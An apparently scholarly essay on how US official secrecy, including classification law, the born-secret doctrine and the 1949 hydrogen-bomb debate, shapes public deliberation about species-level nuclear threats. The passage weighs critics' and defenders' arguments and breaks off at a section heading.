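# Official secrecy and public deliberation about threats to human survival

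## What official secrecy is and what it is said to do to public debate

Official secrecy is a government's use of law to keep information from everyone it has not approved, including its own citizens. Governments do this mainly through classification, which means formally marking information as secret so that only cleared people who need it may see it. Rulers have always guarded troop movements and diplomatic letters, but today's large, permanent systems are much newer. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004), an essay on the American system, dates their real start to the Second World War and the project to build the atomic bomb.

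Since then governments have classified much of what they know about nuclear and biological weapons. These weapons are a species-level threat, meaning a danger that could kill a large share of humanity, end civilisation or cause human extinction. People in every country have a stake in how governments handle them, but very few are allowed to see the classified documents. Critics say secrecy moved decisions that concern everyone into closed national bureaucracies, which treated the danger mainly as a matter of their own state's security or advantage (a habit called national framing). Defenders say secrecy kept dangerous knowledge from spreading. Both sides draw mostly on the example of the United States, which has the best documented system, and their arguments are hard to judge without knowing how that system works.

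### Two legal roots

Nuclear information in the United States falls under an act of Congress. Nearly everything else falls under presidential orders.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. The Act defined it as "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power, as quoted in *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The newer definition, reproduced on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, also includes weapon design and is otherwise about as broad.

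The phrase "all data" is usually read to mean that nuclear information is born secret. It is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it, without any decision by an official. Galison gives the example of a person with no clearance who thinks of a new way to channel X-rays from the fission stage of a hydrogen bomb to its fusion stage, and writes the idea down. Strictly speaking, the law forbids that person to possess the page. Wellerstein says only that the statute is "open to the interpretation" that information is born secret. The government tested its powers in 1979, when it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a journalist with no clearance and little training in physics who had pieced the design together from interviews and encyclopedia articles (Wilson 2021, *The conundrums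 of atomic secrecy*). The government eventually dropped the case, which left the reach of the rule unsettled.

Even here officials make exceptions when they need outside help. A technique for separating uranium isotopes becomes Restricted Data only when it shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of bomb material. Arvin Quist, who wrote a long study of classification for the Department of Energy, said such technology is classified only once it reaches "adolescence". Galison attributes the delay to the department's need for industrial and university research. He doubts that classifying a technique this late works, because the skilled people and the journal articles are already out in the world.

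According to Wilson, Wellerstein thinks Congress might never have created the category without a leak. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946, just as a congressional committee was drafting the law.

The other legal basis for secrecy covers what officials call national security information. Presidents set the rules for it by executive order, and each new order replaces the last. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) counts this as a defect because it leaves secrecy to the discretion of the branch that keeps the secrets. The core condition has been stable, though. Ronald Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) allowed classification only where disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Barack Obama's *Executive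 Order 13526* (2009), now in force, keeps that condition and lists eight subjects that officials may classify, among them military plans, intelligence, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction.

The two roots of secrecy differ in what they cover and in when later readers can see the papers. The presidential order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The official who classifies it must normally set an end date, ten years away by default and at most 25, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Information can be Restricted Data without any connection to the government, and it has no end date. It stays secret until officials find that they can publish it without "undue risk to the common defense and security", in the words of the Atomic Energy Act in *Title 42—The Public Health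 and Welfare* of the United States Code. The same law lets the nuclear authority and the Department of Defense move information about the military use of nuclear weapons out of the category and protect it as defence information. Officials call this Formerly Restricted Data, which is confusing because the information remains secret.

### Who classifies and who may look

Under the presidential orders, only officials with written authority can make an original classification, which is the first decision that something is secret. According to figures Galison cites, 4,132 officials had this authority in 2001, and 999 of them could use the highest level. Everyone else practises derivative classification. A person who repeats, summarises or draws on secret material must carry its marking over to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. Derivative decisions outnumbered original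 ones by more than a hundred to one that year. Most secret documents are therefore secret because somebody copied an earlier judgement about harm, and few of those who copied one ever had to make such a judgement themselves.

A person may read a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible (this is the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Executive Order 13526 defines need-to-know as a finding, made within the executive branch, that someone requires the information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. A voter who wants to judge a nuclear policy cannot meet that definition, however trustworthy, and neither can a foreign scientist who wants to check a casualty estimate. The rule also separates insiders from one another. Galison reports that it left classifiers in different fields unable to compare notes, so each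 group developed its own routines for hiding information.

### The classifier's test

Galison walks the reader through the instructions in the Department of Defense's *Handbook for Writing Security Classification Guidance* (1999). An official with original authority answers four questions in order:

1. Does the United States government own, produce or control the information?
2. Does it fall under one of the listed subjects?
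3. Could its unauthorised disclosure reasonably be expected to damage the national security?
4. How severe would the damage be?

A "no" to any of the first three ends the matter and the information stays unclassified. The answer to the last one fixes the level. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a successor to the handbook, adds guidelines for what counts as damage at each level:

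| Level | Expected damage to national security | Examples in the 2025 manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential | "Damage" | Policies become harder to develop or carry out |
| Secret | "Serious damage" | Disruption of foreign relations; disclosure of significant military plans |
| Top Secret | "Exceptionally grave damage" | Armed aggression against the United States or its allies; compromise of vital defence plans; loss of life |

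An official who writes a classification guide, the document that derivative classifiers will follow, first surveys the state of the art: what anyone has published, what Americans know but have not published, what friendly and unfriendly countries know, and how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work. Next the official must identify the "net national advantage", which the Department of Defense handbook explains as all the values, direct and indirect, that the United States gains or expects to gain from the effort. Eleven factors can provide this advantage, including performance, vulnerabilities, surprise, and even the fact that the government is interested in a subject. The official then chooses which items to protect and estimates how long each will stay secret.

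The Department of Defense's 2025 manual keeps all eleven factors and adds dozens of prompts. One is whether knowledge of an American achievement would spur a foreign nation to speed up its own efforts. This important question about arms races appears under the heading of lead time, which concerns how long the United States can stay ahead.

The classifier never has to consider harm to humanity. Executive Order 13526 defines damage to the national security as harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, and the Atomic Energy Act uses a similar standard, "common defense and security". Suppose a secret study found that an American war plan would kill many people in neutral countries. The government owns the study, military plans are on the list of subjects that may be classified, and disclosure would plausibly damage relations with the neutral countries. On a straightforward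 reading of the test, the danger to foreigners is a reason to classify the study. None of the four questions allows the classifier to count that danger as a reason for release.

Other parts of the rules limit secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban responds to past abuse. Harris relates that in the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission quietly stretched the "Restricted" label to cover information that might hurt its own position, including experiments in which scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their consent. An agency head may also release information in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the damage, although the order leaves this to the agency head's discretion and gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court. The Atomic Energy Act is more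 open in its stated aims. It directs officials to encourage a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" to promote scientific progress and public understanding, and it restricts exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations only until effective international safeguards exist. Congress made both principles subject to the common defence.

The wording of the test establishes only which matters officials need not consider. A classifier decides who may read a paper, and a president who reads it is still free to think about the whole world. Only the historical record can show whether officials actually failed to consider those matters.

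### Four claims and the replies to them

Critics of secrecy tend to combine several complaints. Galison's essay alone covers wasted money, doomed weapons programmes, failures to contain knowledge, and a threat to democracy. The case against secrecy about threats to human survival is easier to test when split into four claims, since some could be true and others false.

The most familiar complaint about secrecy is that it narrows who decides. Harper frames this as a problem of accountability, arguing that overclassification (classifying information whose release would do no real harm, or keeping it secret after the harm has passed) deprives the public and lawmakers of insight into whether government actions are lawful or effective. Defenders answer that voters choose the president and Congress so that someone can act for them on matters they cannot see. They can add that the group with access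 is not tiny, since some four million Americans held clearances when Galison wrote. Wellerstein's history broadly supports the critics, but one of his observations is more awkward for them. The government released a great deal about nuclear testing and its harms after the Cold War, yet what struck him most, in the passage Wilson quotes, was "that so little has changed". If disclosure leaves policy roughly where it was, something besides secrecy was keeping the public out.

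Critics also claim that secrecy lowers the quality of what insiders know, because fewer people can catch their mistakes. Galison argues that the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser rested on assumptions that open, international review would have refuted, and cites $2.7 billion lost on the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft. These cases are suggestive but weak on their own, because open programmes fail too and Galison gives no failure rate for either kind. Defenders of secrecy argue that insiders hold data nobody else has, can speak frankly, and can bring in cleared reviewers of their own. Settling this would take cases where people inside and outside the system worked on the same question.

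A third claim, that secrecy favours national over species-level reasoning, is central to the dispute. The classifier's test may be one mechanism, and scholars of securitization (the political act of presenting something as a threat to survival so that emergency measures are accepted) propose others. One reply is that the two kinds of reasoning often lead to the same conclusion, since keeping bomb designs out of circulation protects everybody. Another is that the United States had no cooperative partner. Introducing a roundtable on Wellerstein's book, Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, judge it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported international control of atomic weapons in the 1940s. Critics also do not always address causation. Governments put their own nations first in much of what they do openly, so critics need evidence suggesting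 that secrecy made national framing worse, not just examples of it in secret documents.

Finally, critics say that secrecy adds too little safety to justify these harms. Galison points out that Britain and China built thermonuclear weapons soon after the United States and the Soviet Union, despite an all-out effort to keep control of such weapons. Wellerstein argues that nuclear knowledge is unusually hard to hold back because it rests on physics that anyone with the right training can work out. Defenders can reply that even a delay of some years may be very valuable if it gives diplomacy time to work. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues also note that, even on Wellerstein's critical account, many nuclear secrets need to stay out of the public domain. A long enough delay could justify secrecy even if the critics are right about everything else.

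No single kind of evidence bears on all four claims. Theory gives reasons to expect a national bias, or to expect secrecy to be worth having. Declassified archives and organisational histories can show who took part in decisions and what they counted as a drawback, while rival scientific studies help check the quality of inside knowledge. Administrative statistics measure how much the government classifies. The best sources on the benefits of secrecy are comparisons between countries' nuclear programmes and case reports from the life sciences. Experiments and surveys record how the public reacts to secrecy and disclosure. Most of this record is American, because the American archive is the most open. Harris observes that Wellerstein had no clearance and used no information that is currently secret, whereas Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues think a full account of Soviet nuclear secrecy is still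 a long way off. American findings may therefore understate what secrecy does in states that release less.

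## Theories of why secrecy favours the nation, and the case for secrecy

Anyone who claims that secrecy favours the nation has to explain why people inside the system would be more likely than people outside it to put the nation first. Sociologists and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms, but most explain secrecy better than they explain national framing, and it is easy to mistake one kind of explanation for the other.

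### Declaring an emergency

Securitization theory comes mainly from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose circle is known as the Copenhagen School. Their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* kept the traditional idea that security is about survival. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they shifted the object of study from threats themselves to the way people turn an issue into a matter of life and death. Someone with standing, usually a political leader, declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable (the "referent object"). If an audience accepts the claim, the leader can take measures that ordinary rules would forbid. The book's examples include secrecy, conscription and special taxes.

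Secrecy is an unusual emergency measure because it makes the emergency itself harder for citizens to judge. Citizens who doubt the need for conscription can look at the evidence for the threat. If that evidence is secret, they have to take the claim on trust, and they cannot easily tell when the danger has passed. This plausibly explains how wartime secrecy became permanent.

The theory fits the American system less well in other ways. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act as ordinary legislation, and most classification today is routine marking, with no speech or audience. The 1998 book explains such cases as institutionalised securitization, in which everyone takes the urgency for granted. This description seems right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both a dramatic speech and its absence can count as evidence for it. Baele and Jalea (2022), reviewing the wider literature,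 describe a moment of questioning and perhaps outright doubt about the theory.

The argument also has a gap, because it does not require the referent object to be a nation. A leader could declare humanity in danger and claim emergency powers on its behalf.

### Why humanity makes a weak referent object

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a nation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver restate why their school expects it to be rare. States can easily present one another as threats, but it is harder to find an audience for a claim made on behalf of the whole world. Buzan and Wæver then argue that more securitization happens at this larger scale than the school had allowed.

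Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, tried to explain why such attempts fail. The memorial post *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which starts from the fact that no world authority can speak for humanity. The great powers therefore decide whether a danger to everyone gets an emergency response. Two narratives compete for their leaders' attention, one in which humanity is in danger and one in which the nation is. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence domestic groups had over their audiences, and what leaders believed about the threats. Where these favour the national narrative, fear of a rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. His cases were the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and artificial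 intelligence since 2014. The first ended in deadlock over the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international atomic authority.

Three cases are too few to separate three causes, and scholars can dispute how to score each case. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubted in *Nathan Sears* (2023) that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thought the limits on anti-missile defences were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, instead explain the failures through ideas about time, since a claim that humanity may perish is also a claim that its time may be finite. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*,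 argues that nuclear weapons have become part of the identity of the states that own them, so disarmament threatens that identity even where it would make the state safer.

Secrecy is not one of Sears's three conditions, but it could work through one of them, the influence of domestic groups. Officials who control the secret evidence can tell the public about the rival's missiles and say little about what a war would do to everyone. But national framing can also take hold without secrecy. *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, an essay from E-International Relations, argues that presenting climate change as a security threat made it a matter of state politics centred on national interest. If the essay is right, secrecy cannot be the cause in that case, because climate science is very open.

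Acting for humanity might not reduce secrecy either, since an official who does so sincerely could have as many reasons to withhold information as one who acts for a country. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that Sears assumed the logic of security would stay the same when applied to protecting a species instead of a state. They think the logic still reflects its national origins, so the likely result is a global security elite using familiar methods inside the existing hierarchy of states.

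### Secrets as property

Max Weber, the German sociologist, argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that officials have power over politicians because they know more, and that they can preserve this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. He accepted that some secrecy is necessary where an organisation faces rivals, as in diplomacy and war. But he complained that officials extend it far beyond those areas, and that they prefer a badly informed parliament because it cannot challenge them.

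The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired a federal commission on secrecy, developed the idea in *Secrecy: The American Experience* (1998). Moynihan treated secrecy as a form of regulation that determines what citizens may know, whereas most regulations prescribe what they may do. Most regulations are also published, so the people they burden can complain. Citizens cannot see how far secrecy extends or what it covers, so an agency can impose it with very little resistance. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as assets and trade them with one another, which leads each agency to hoard them. In his best-known example, the Army decoded Soviet intelligence cables in the 1940s and kept the results from President Truman. Historians dispute how much Truman learned by other routes.

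This mechanism needs neither an emergency nor bad intentions, and it predicts secrecy in quiet years, about dull subjects, and between offices of the same government. It is weaker as an explanation of national framing. Weber and Moynihan give reason to expect that officials will favour their own agency, and if the Army really did withhold the cables from the president, it put itself ahead of the nation. To explain national framing, one has to add that the agencies holding nuclear secrets have national missions and that their staff write for readers who share those missions. This addition is plausible, and the "net national advantage" that a classification guide must identify is one sign of it, but it is not part of either theory.

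### Guardians, monarchs and voters

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the democratic theorist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in practice handed nuclear policy to guardians. Guardianship is the idea, going back to Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule the rest. The usual defence is that nuclear policy is too technical for voters. Dahl replied that the central decisions are moral, such as how many deaths a government may risk and for what purpose, and that technical training gives specialists no special competence to make them. Secrecy makes guardianship harder to end, because a public without the facts will look incompetent to anyone who has them.

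Elaine Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) is about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs large numbers of people to fight it, any of whom may refuse. A nuclear launch bypasses both checks. Scarry concludes that the arrangement is unconstitutional. Little of this argument depends on secrecy, since the president's sole authority to order a launch has been public knowledge for decades.

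In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), the political scientist Sterre van Buuren tries to separate the conflicts with democracy that are inherent in nuclear weapons from those that follow from beliefs about strategy. Under van Buuren's procedural standard, citizens must be able to control policy through elections, independent organisations or direct participation. All of these require enough information to judge what the government is doing.

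Take the concentration of power in one leader. It is necessary only if a chain of assumptions holds:

- the state must be able to strike back after a nuclear attack;
- it must do so within minutes, before the attack destroys the weapons or the leadership;
- an elected civilian has to give the order.

A government can reject any of these. Missile submarines can survive an attack and fire weeks later. India has chosen delayed retaliation, which leaves time to reconstitute a government. Some strategists believe in "existential deterrence", the view that an arsenal deters by existing, whatever its owner has promised to do with it. The argument from speed also doesn't apply to a decision to use nuclear weapons first. The United States estimated in 1985 that it would have two or three days to make that decision if the Soviet Union attacked Europe.

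According to van Buuren, states justify secrecy as a way to prevent the spread of weapons, protect their forces from attack, and keep their threats believable. Nobody knows how much secrecy any of these goals requires, so cautious officials apply too much. The need for believable threats causes the most trouble. If most voters want their country to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out, they cannot say so in public, because the threat would stop working. Candidates who share their view have to sound like candidates who would really launch, so voters cannot tell them apart. Van Buuren argues that a government that relied on existential deterrence could be much more open, publishing the costs, risks and history of its arsenal while protecting technical details.

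India does not fit this argument well. It adopted one of the looser strategies, yet van Buuren reports that it hides even the costs of its nuclear energy programme. Van Buuren traces this secrecy to earlier attempts to avoid American scrutiny and to worries about the arsenal's survival. If that is correct, changing one assumption about strategy would probably do little to make the records public.

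Other conflicts would remain under any strategy. Nuclear war is fast, needs only a handful of people, and may destroy the institutions that could hold anyone to account. It also affects people who have no vote in the countries that wage it. In a shorter piece, *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren points out that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, about 6 per cent of humanity would have had a say. This exclusion is important to the claim that secrecy favours national over species-level reasoning. Full disclosure inside a nuclear state would give foreigners better arguments but no vote, and it would improve deliberation among the state's own citizens, who may well prefer their own survival to that of strangers.

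### Silence without a stamp

Debate can also narrow even when nothing is classified. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, argued in a 2016 article that scholars of nuclear weapons censor themselves because they want policymakers to find their work relevant. They leave out futures that policymakers would dismiss, such as complete nuclear abolition, so the public hears about fewer options than the evidence warrants. Releasing documents would not obviously solve this problem.

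Self-censorship is difficult to demonstrate, because a scholar who thinks nuclear abolition is impossible and one who is afraid to discuss it publish the same articles. Still, some historical evidence suggests that ideas are excluded partly because experts do not take them seriously. In *Reclaiming nuclear politics*, Van Munster and Sylvest (2014) recover the work of Günther Anders, John Herz, Lewis Mumford and Bertrand Russell, who all argued publicly in the 1950s and early 1960s that the hydrogen bomb had made national security obsolete as a guide to survival. The extensive nuclear secrecy of the time did not prevent them from reasoning about the species, but conventional histories of strategic thought rarely include such critics.

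Critics of secrecy can answer that these writers might have had more influence with official casualty estimates. That may be true, but the writers themselves mainly stressed people's ability to imagine what the weapons could do, and more data would have helped with that only up to a point.

### The case for secrecy

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about risks to human survival, gave defenders of secrecy a vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Bostrom distinguishes many kinds, including data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details, such as the idea that a chain reaction could power a weapon.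 Drawing attention to a danger that is already known can also help someone who is looking for one.

Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication. A government that keeps a bomb design secret this year can publish it next year, but if it publishes the design and regrets it, every interested state already has a copy. When the possible harm is very large and officials are unsure how likely it is, waiting keeps both options open.

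A further argument for giving the decision to a central authority comes from a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The probability that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Even if every laboratory is careful, the result can still come out, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. A rule that binds everybody, as the born secret doctrine was meant to, removes this problem by making everything depend on one authority, whose mistakes nobody else may be able to notice.

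The case for keeping bomb designs secret does not rely on national advantage, since the designs endanger people everywhere. Some military secrets, such as the locations of a country's missile submarines, also make both that country and its enemies safer. If an enemy knew where all the submarines were, it might be tempted to destroy them in a first strike, and the country might be tempted to launch its missiles before losing them.

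Secrecy can also help in negotiation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, on condition that the promise stayed secret. Kennedy would have found this concession much harder to make in public, and it probably helped to end the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. But the secrecy also let Americans believe for years that firmness alone had made the Soviet Union back down, and that belief was a bad guide for handling the next crisis.

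The remaining objection is that citizens cannot consent to what they cannot see. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can debate and approve a policy of keeping certain things secret without learning the secrets, just as they can approve of unmarked police cars without being told where the cars are. On his account, secrecy is legitimate if the public has authorised the rule and can revisit it, and if the secrets eventually become public. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar accepts that a constitutional democracy may authorise secrecy, but he is more pessimistic about enforcement because voters, legislators and judges mostly depend on officials for evidence of whether those officials are following the rule. He defends some unauthorised disclosures of wrongdoing, under strict conditions, as an imperfect but irreplaceable check.

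I think this is a strong case for some secrecy, but a much weaker defence of the secrecy that nuclear states practise. Bostrom's argument applies best to technical details, whereas voters mostly need to know about costs, accidents, expected deaths and the circumstances in which leaders would launch. Defenders can reply that harmless pieces of information become dangerous when combined, as Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb seemed to show, though the article is equally good evidence that secrecy fails to contain the pieces. Van Buuren's point about threats is also a problem for Thompson's test, because a government cannot hold an honest public debate about whether to bluff.

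Publication is irreversible, but so are many things governments do while the public is uninformed, such as exposing people to fallout or starting a war. A government that withholds a document can still release it later, but by then it may be too late to change the policy.

### Whose survival

Critics and defenders of secrecy both appeal to survival. In *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, Considine (2025) challenges them to say what they mean by it. Supporters of deterrence and disarmament disagree about how to survive, but both treat survival as the obvious purpose of nuclear politics. Considine objects that the word is now used to justify almost anything. Nuclear-armed states claim a right to risk annihilation to preserve their "vital interests" or, in Britain's case, a "way of life". In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons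 would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other at the risk of its own life. Considine notes that no bottle confines the conflict to the two of them, and the image leaves out everyone else who would die. An argument made wholly in terms of human extinction would also leave out people whom nuclear weapons have already harmed, including communities near uranium mines and test sites. According to Van Buuren, secrecy facilitated the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians during French testing in Polynesia.

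One can accept all this and still think that avoiding extinction matters more than anything else. But Considine's argument rules out treating the survival of a state and the survival of humanity as interchangeable, because a secret that helps a state survive may raise the risk to the species, and vice versa.

### What to look for in the evidence

The theories are useful mainly because they lead to different expectations about the records.

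| Explanation | What the records should show | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securitization | Secrecy grows after leaders declare an emergency and outlasts it | Secrecy grows at the same rate whatever leaders declare |
| Great-power rivalry | National framing rises and falls with rivalry, in public as well as in secret | Leaders put humanity first at the height of rivalry |
| Bureaucratic hoarding | Agencies withhold information from one another, even where no enemy could use it | Secrecy closely follows the damage that release would do |
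| Strategic assumptions | States with less demanding ideas of deterrence disclose more | Those states disclose as little as the others |
| Self-censorship | Scholars without clearances avoid the same options as officials | Debate widens soon after documents come out |
| Information hazards | Secrecy delays dangerous programmes | Rivals do as well from open sources |

We can't tell from any of these theories how often its mechanism operates or how large the effect is. Their proponents chose examples that illustrate the mechanism, and several mechanisms can operate in the same office at once. A secret memorandum that counts only American deaths could be the result of rivalry or hoarding, or its author might have written the same thing in a newspaper. To tell whether secrecy made a difference, one would want to know what the same people said in public, and what people without clearances said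 when they faced the same decision.

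## How the first nuclear decisions were made behind closed doors

Governments have released enough minutes, letters and diaries for historians to follow several early nuclear decisions almost day by day. Historians can tell from these records whom officials shut out, but not what a wider group would have decided, because the wider debate never happened. In a few cases, though, part of a secret argument became public while it was still going on, and those cases come closest to testing what a wider debate would have changed.

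### The scientists' bid for international control

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report for the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted an arms race that only international control could stop. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such control required, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, in front of representatives of many nations.

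The report had almost no effect. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether the secretary, Henry Stimson, ever saw it, and the committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The Scientific Panel (1945), four senior physicists whom that committee consulted, saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand and inviting their ideas on cooperation. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the Chicago authors, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", so that scientists could write to Washington, or go there, and never get a reaction.

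Because the project was secret, these scientists had nobody else to persuade. They could not go to the newspapers, and most of Congress did not know the project existed. Even Harry Truman knew very little as vice-president. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, notes that he learned about the bomb only 12 days after becoming president. Most readers first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, after the Manhattan Project had required eight changes to the text.

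By then international control was official policy. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had asked a small board chaired by David Lilienthal to work out a plan. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. In March 1946 the government published the plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The board doubted that inspectors could catch cheating in plants that nations ran for themselves. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant, so that finding a nationally run one would be enough to prove a violation. The United States would disclose what it knew in stages as the system took shape.

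Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A United Nations commission endorsed the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so it had no prospect of taking effect. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later talks records a working committee voting 7 to 2 in 1949 that further discussion of the existing proposals would serve no useful purpose.

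The Baruch Plan was public and its opponents rejected it in public, so closed meetings cannot explain its failure. Secrecy mattered more as an issue in the negotiations, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans still held the bombs and much of the knowledge. A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues point out that the designers of the Soviet bomb were committed to matching the United States, and that dissident Soviet scientists began calling for abolition only in the 1960s.

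### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Americans detected the residue within weeks. According to Wellerstein's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021), Truman wanted to keep the discovery quiet to avoid panic, but Lilienthal and others persuaded him to make a short announcement. The debate over how to respond stayed secret. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

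The commission, which Lilienthal now chaired, turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair. They heard from a State Department official, an intelligence officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other military men. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. One bomb could damage hundreds of square miles, and more deuterium would make it bigger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering it.

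All eight opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex stating that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They feared the global effects of radioactivity from even a few explosions, warned that the Super might become a weapon of genocide, and said nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex calling the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole". They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build one, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

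The Super's critics did not oppose nuclear weapons as such. In the same report, they asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. The majority also argued from national interest that the existing stockpile could answer a Soviet Super and that owning a Super would damage America's standing abroad.

The commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against going ahead. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. In November Lilienthal sent Truman the commission's memorandum, which the State Department later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. In it, the commission raised the possibility that about ten of these bombs would pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent, and said it hoped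 for a tentative answer soon. Strauss argued in his own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy.

Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, rejected the moral case against the hydrogen bomb in a top secret letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He argued that there was no moral difference between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. A hydrogen bomb might destroy 1,000 square miles, he wrote, but so would 143 atomic bombs, and conventional raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had already killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He treated radioactive contamination as an argument added to pad the case, having heard that it would be no worse than the aftermath of ordinary atomic bombs. He believed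 the country's first duty was to do what was necessary to win.

McMahon also claimed to be thinking of humanity. He argued that horror at the Super could push people everywhere to demand international control, and that an American victory would at least guarantee that control. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Soviet leaders would build the weapon whatever the Americans did, and about what would follow if only the Soviets had it.

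In 1949 some of the best-informed scientists in the United States argued in writing, and in strong terms, for the interests of humanity as a whole, but they were overruled. Critics of secrecy sometimes write as if nobody inside the system had made this case. They could more defensibly object that the scientists had to make it to officials whose job was to protect the country, and could not take it to anyone else.

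They did want to take it further. In fact almost everyone in the dispute wanted the public to hear something:

| Who | On building the Super | On telling the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory committee majority (six) | Never | Declassify enough to explain the scale of destruction, but not how to ignite the bomb |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite others to do the same | Tell Americans and the world that it is wrong on ethical principles |
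| Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Not at this time | Publish the decision, with facts about the weapon's effects |
| Dean and Strauss | If a secret approach to Moscow fails | Announce the programme when it goes ahead |
| McMahon | As fast as possible | Have the president address the United Nations |

The commission told Truman that general discussion would reveal no secrets because the basic principles were already well known. The policy question could therefore have been discussed openly without exposing the design.

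### The senator on television

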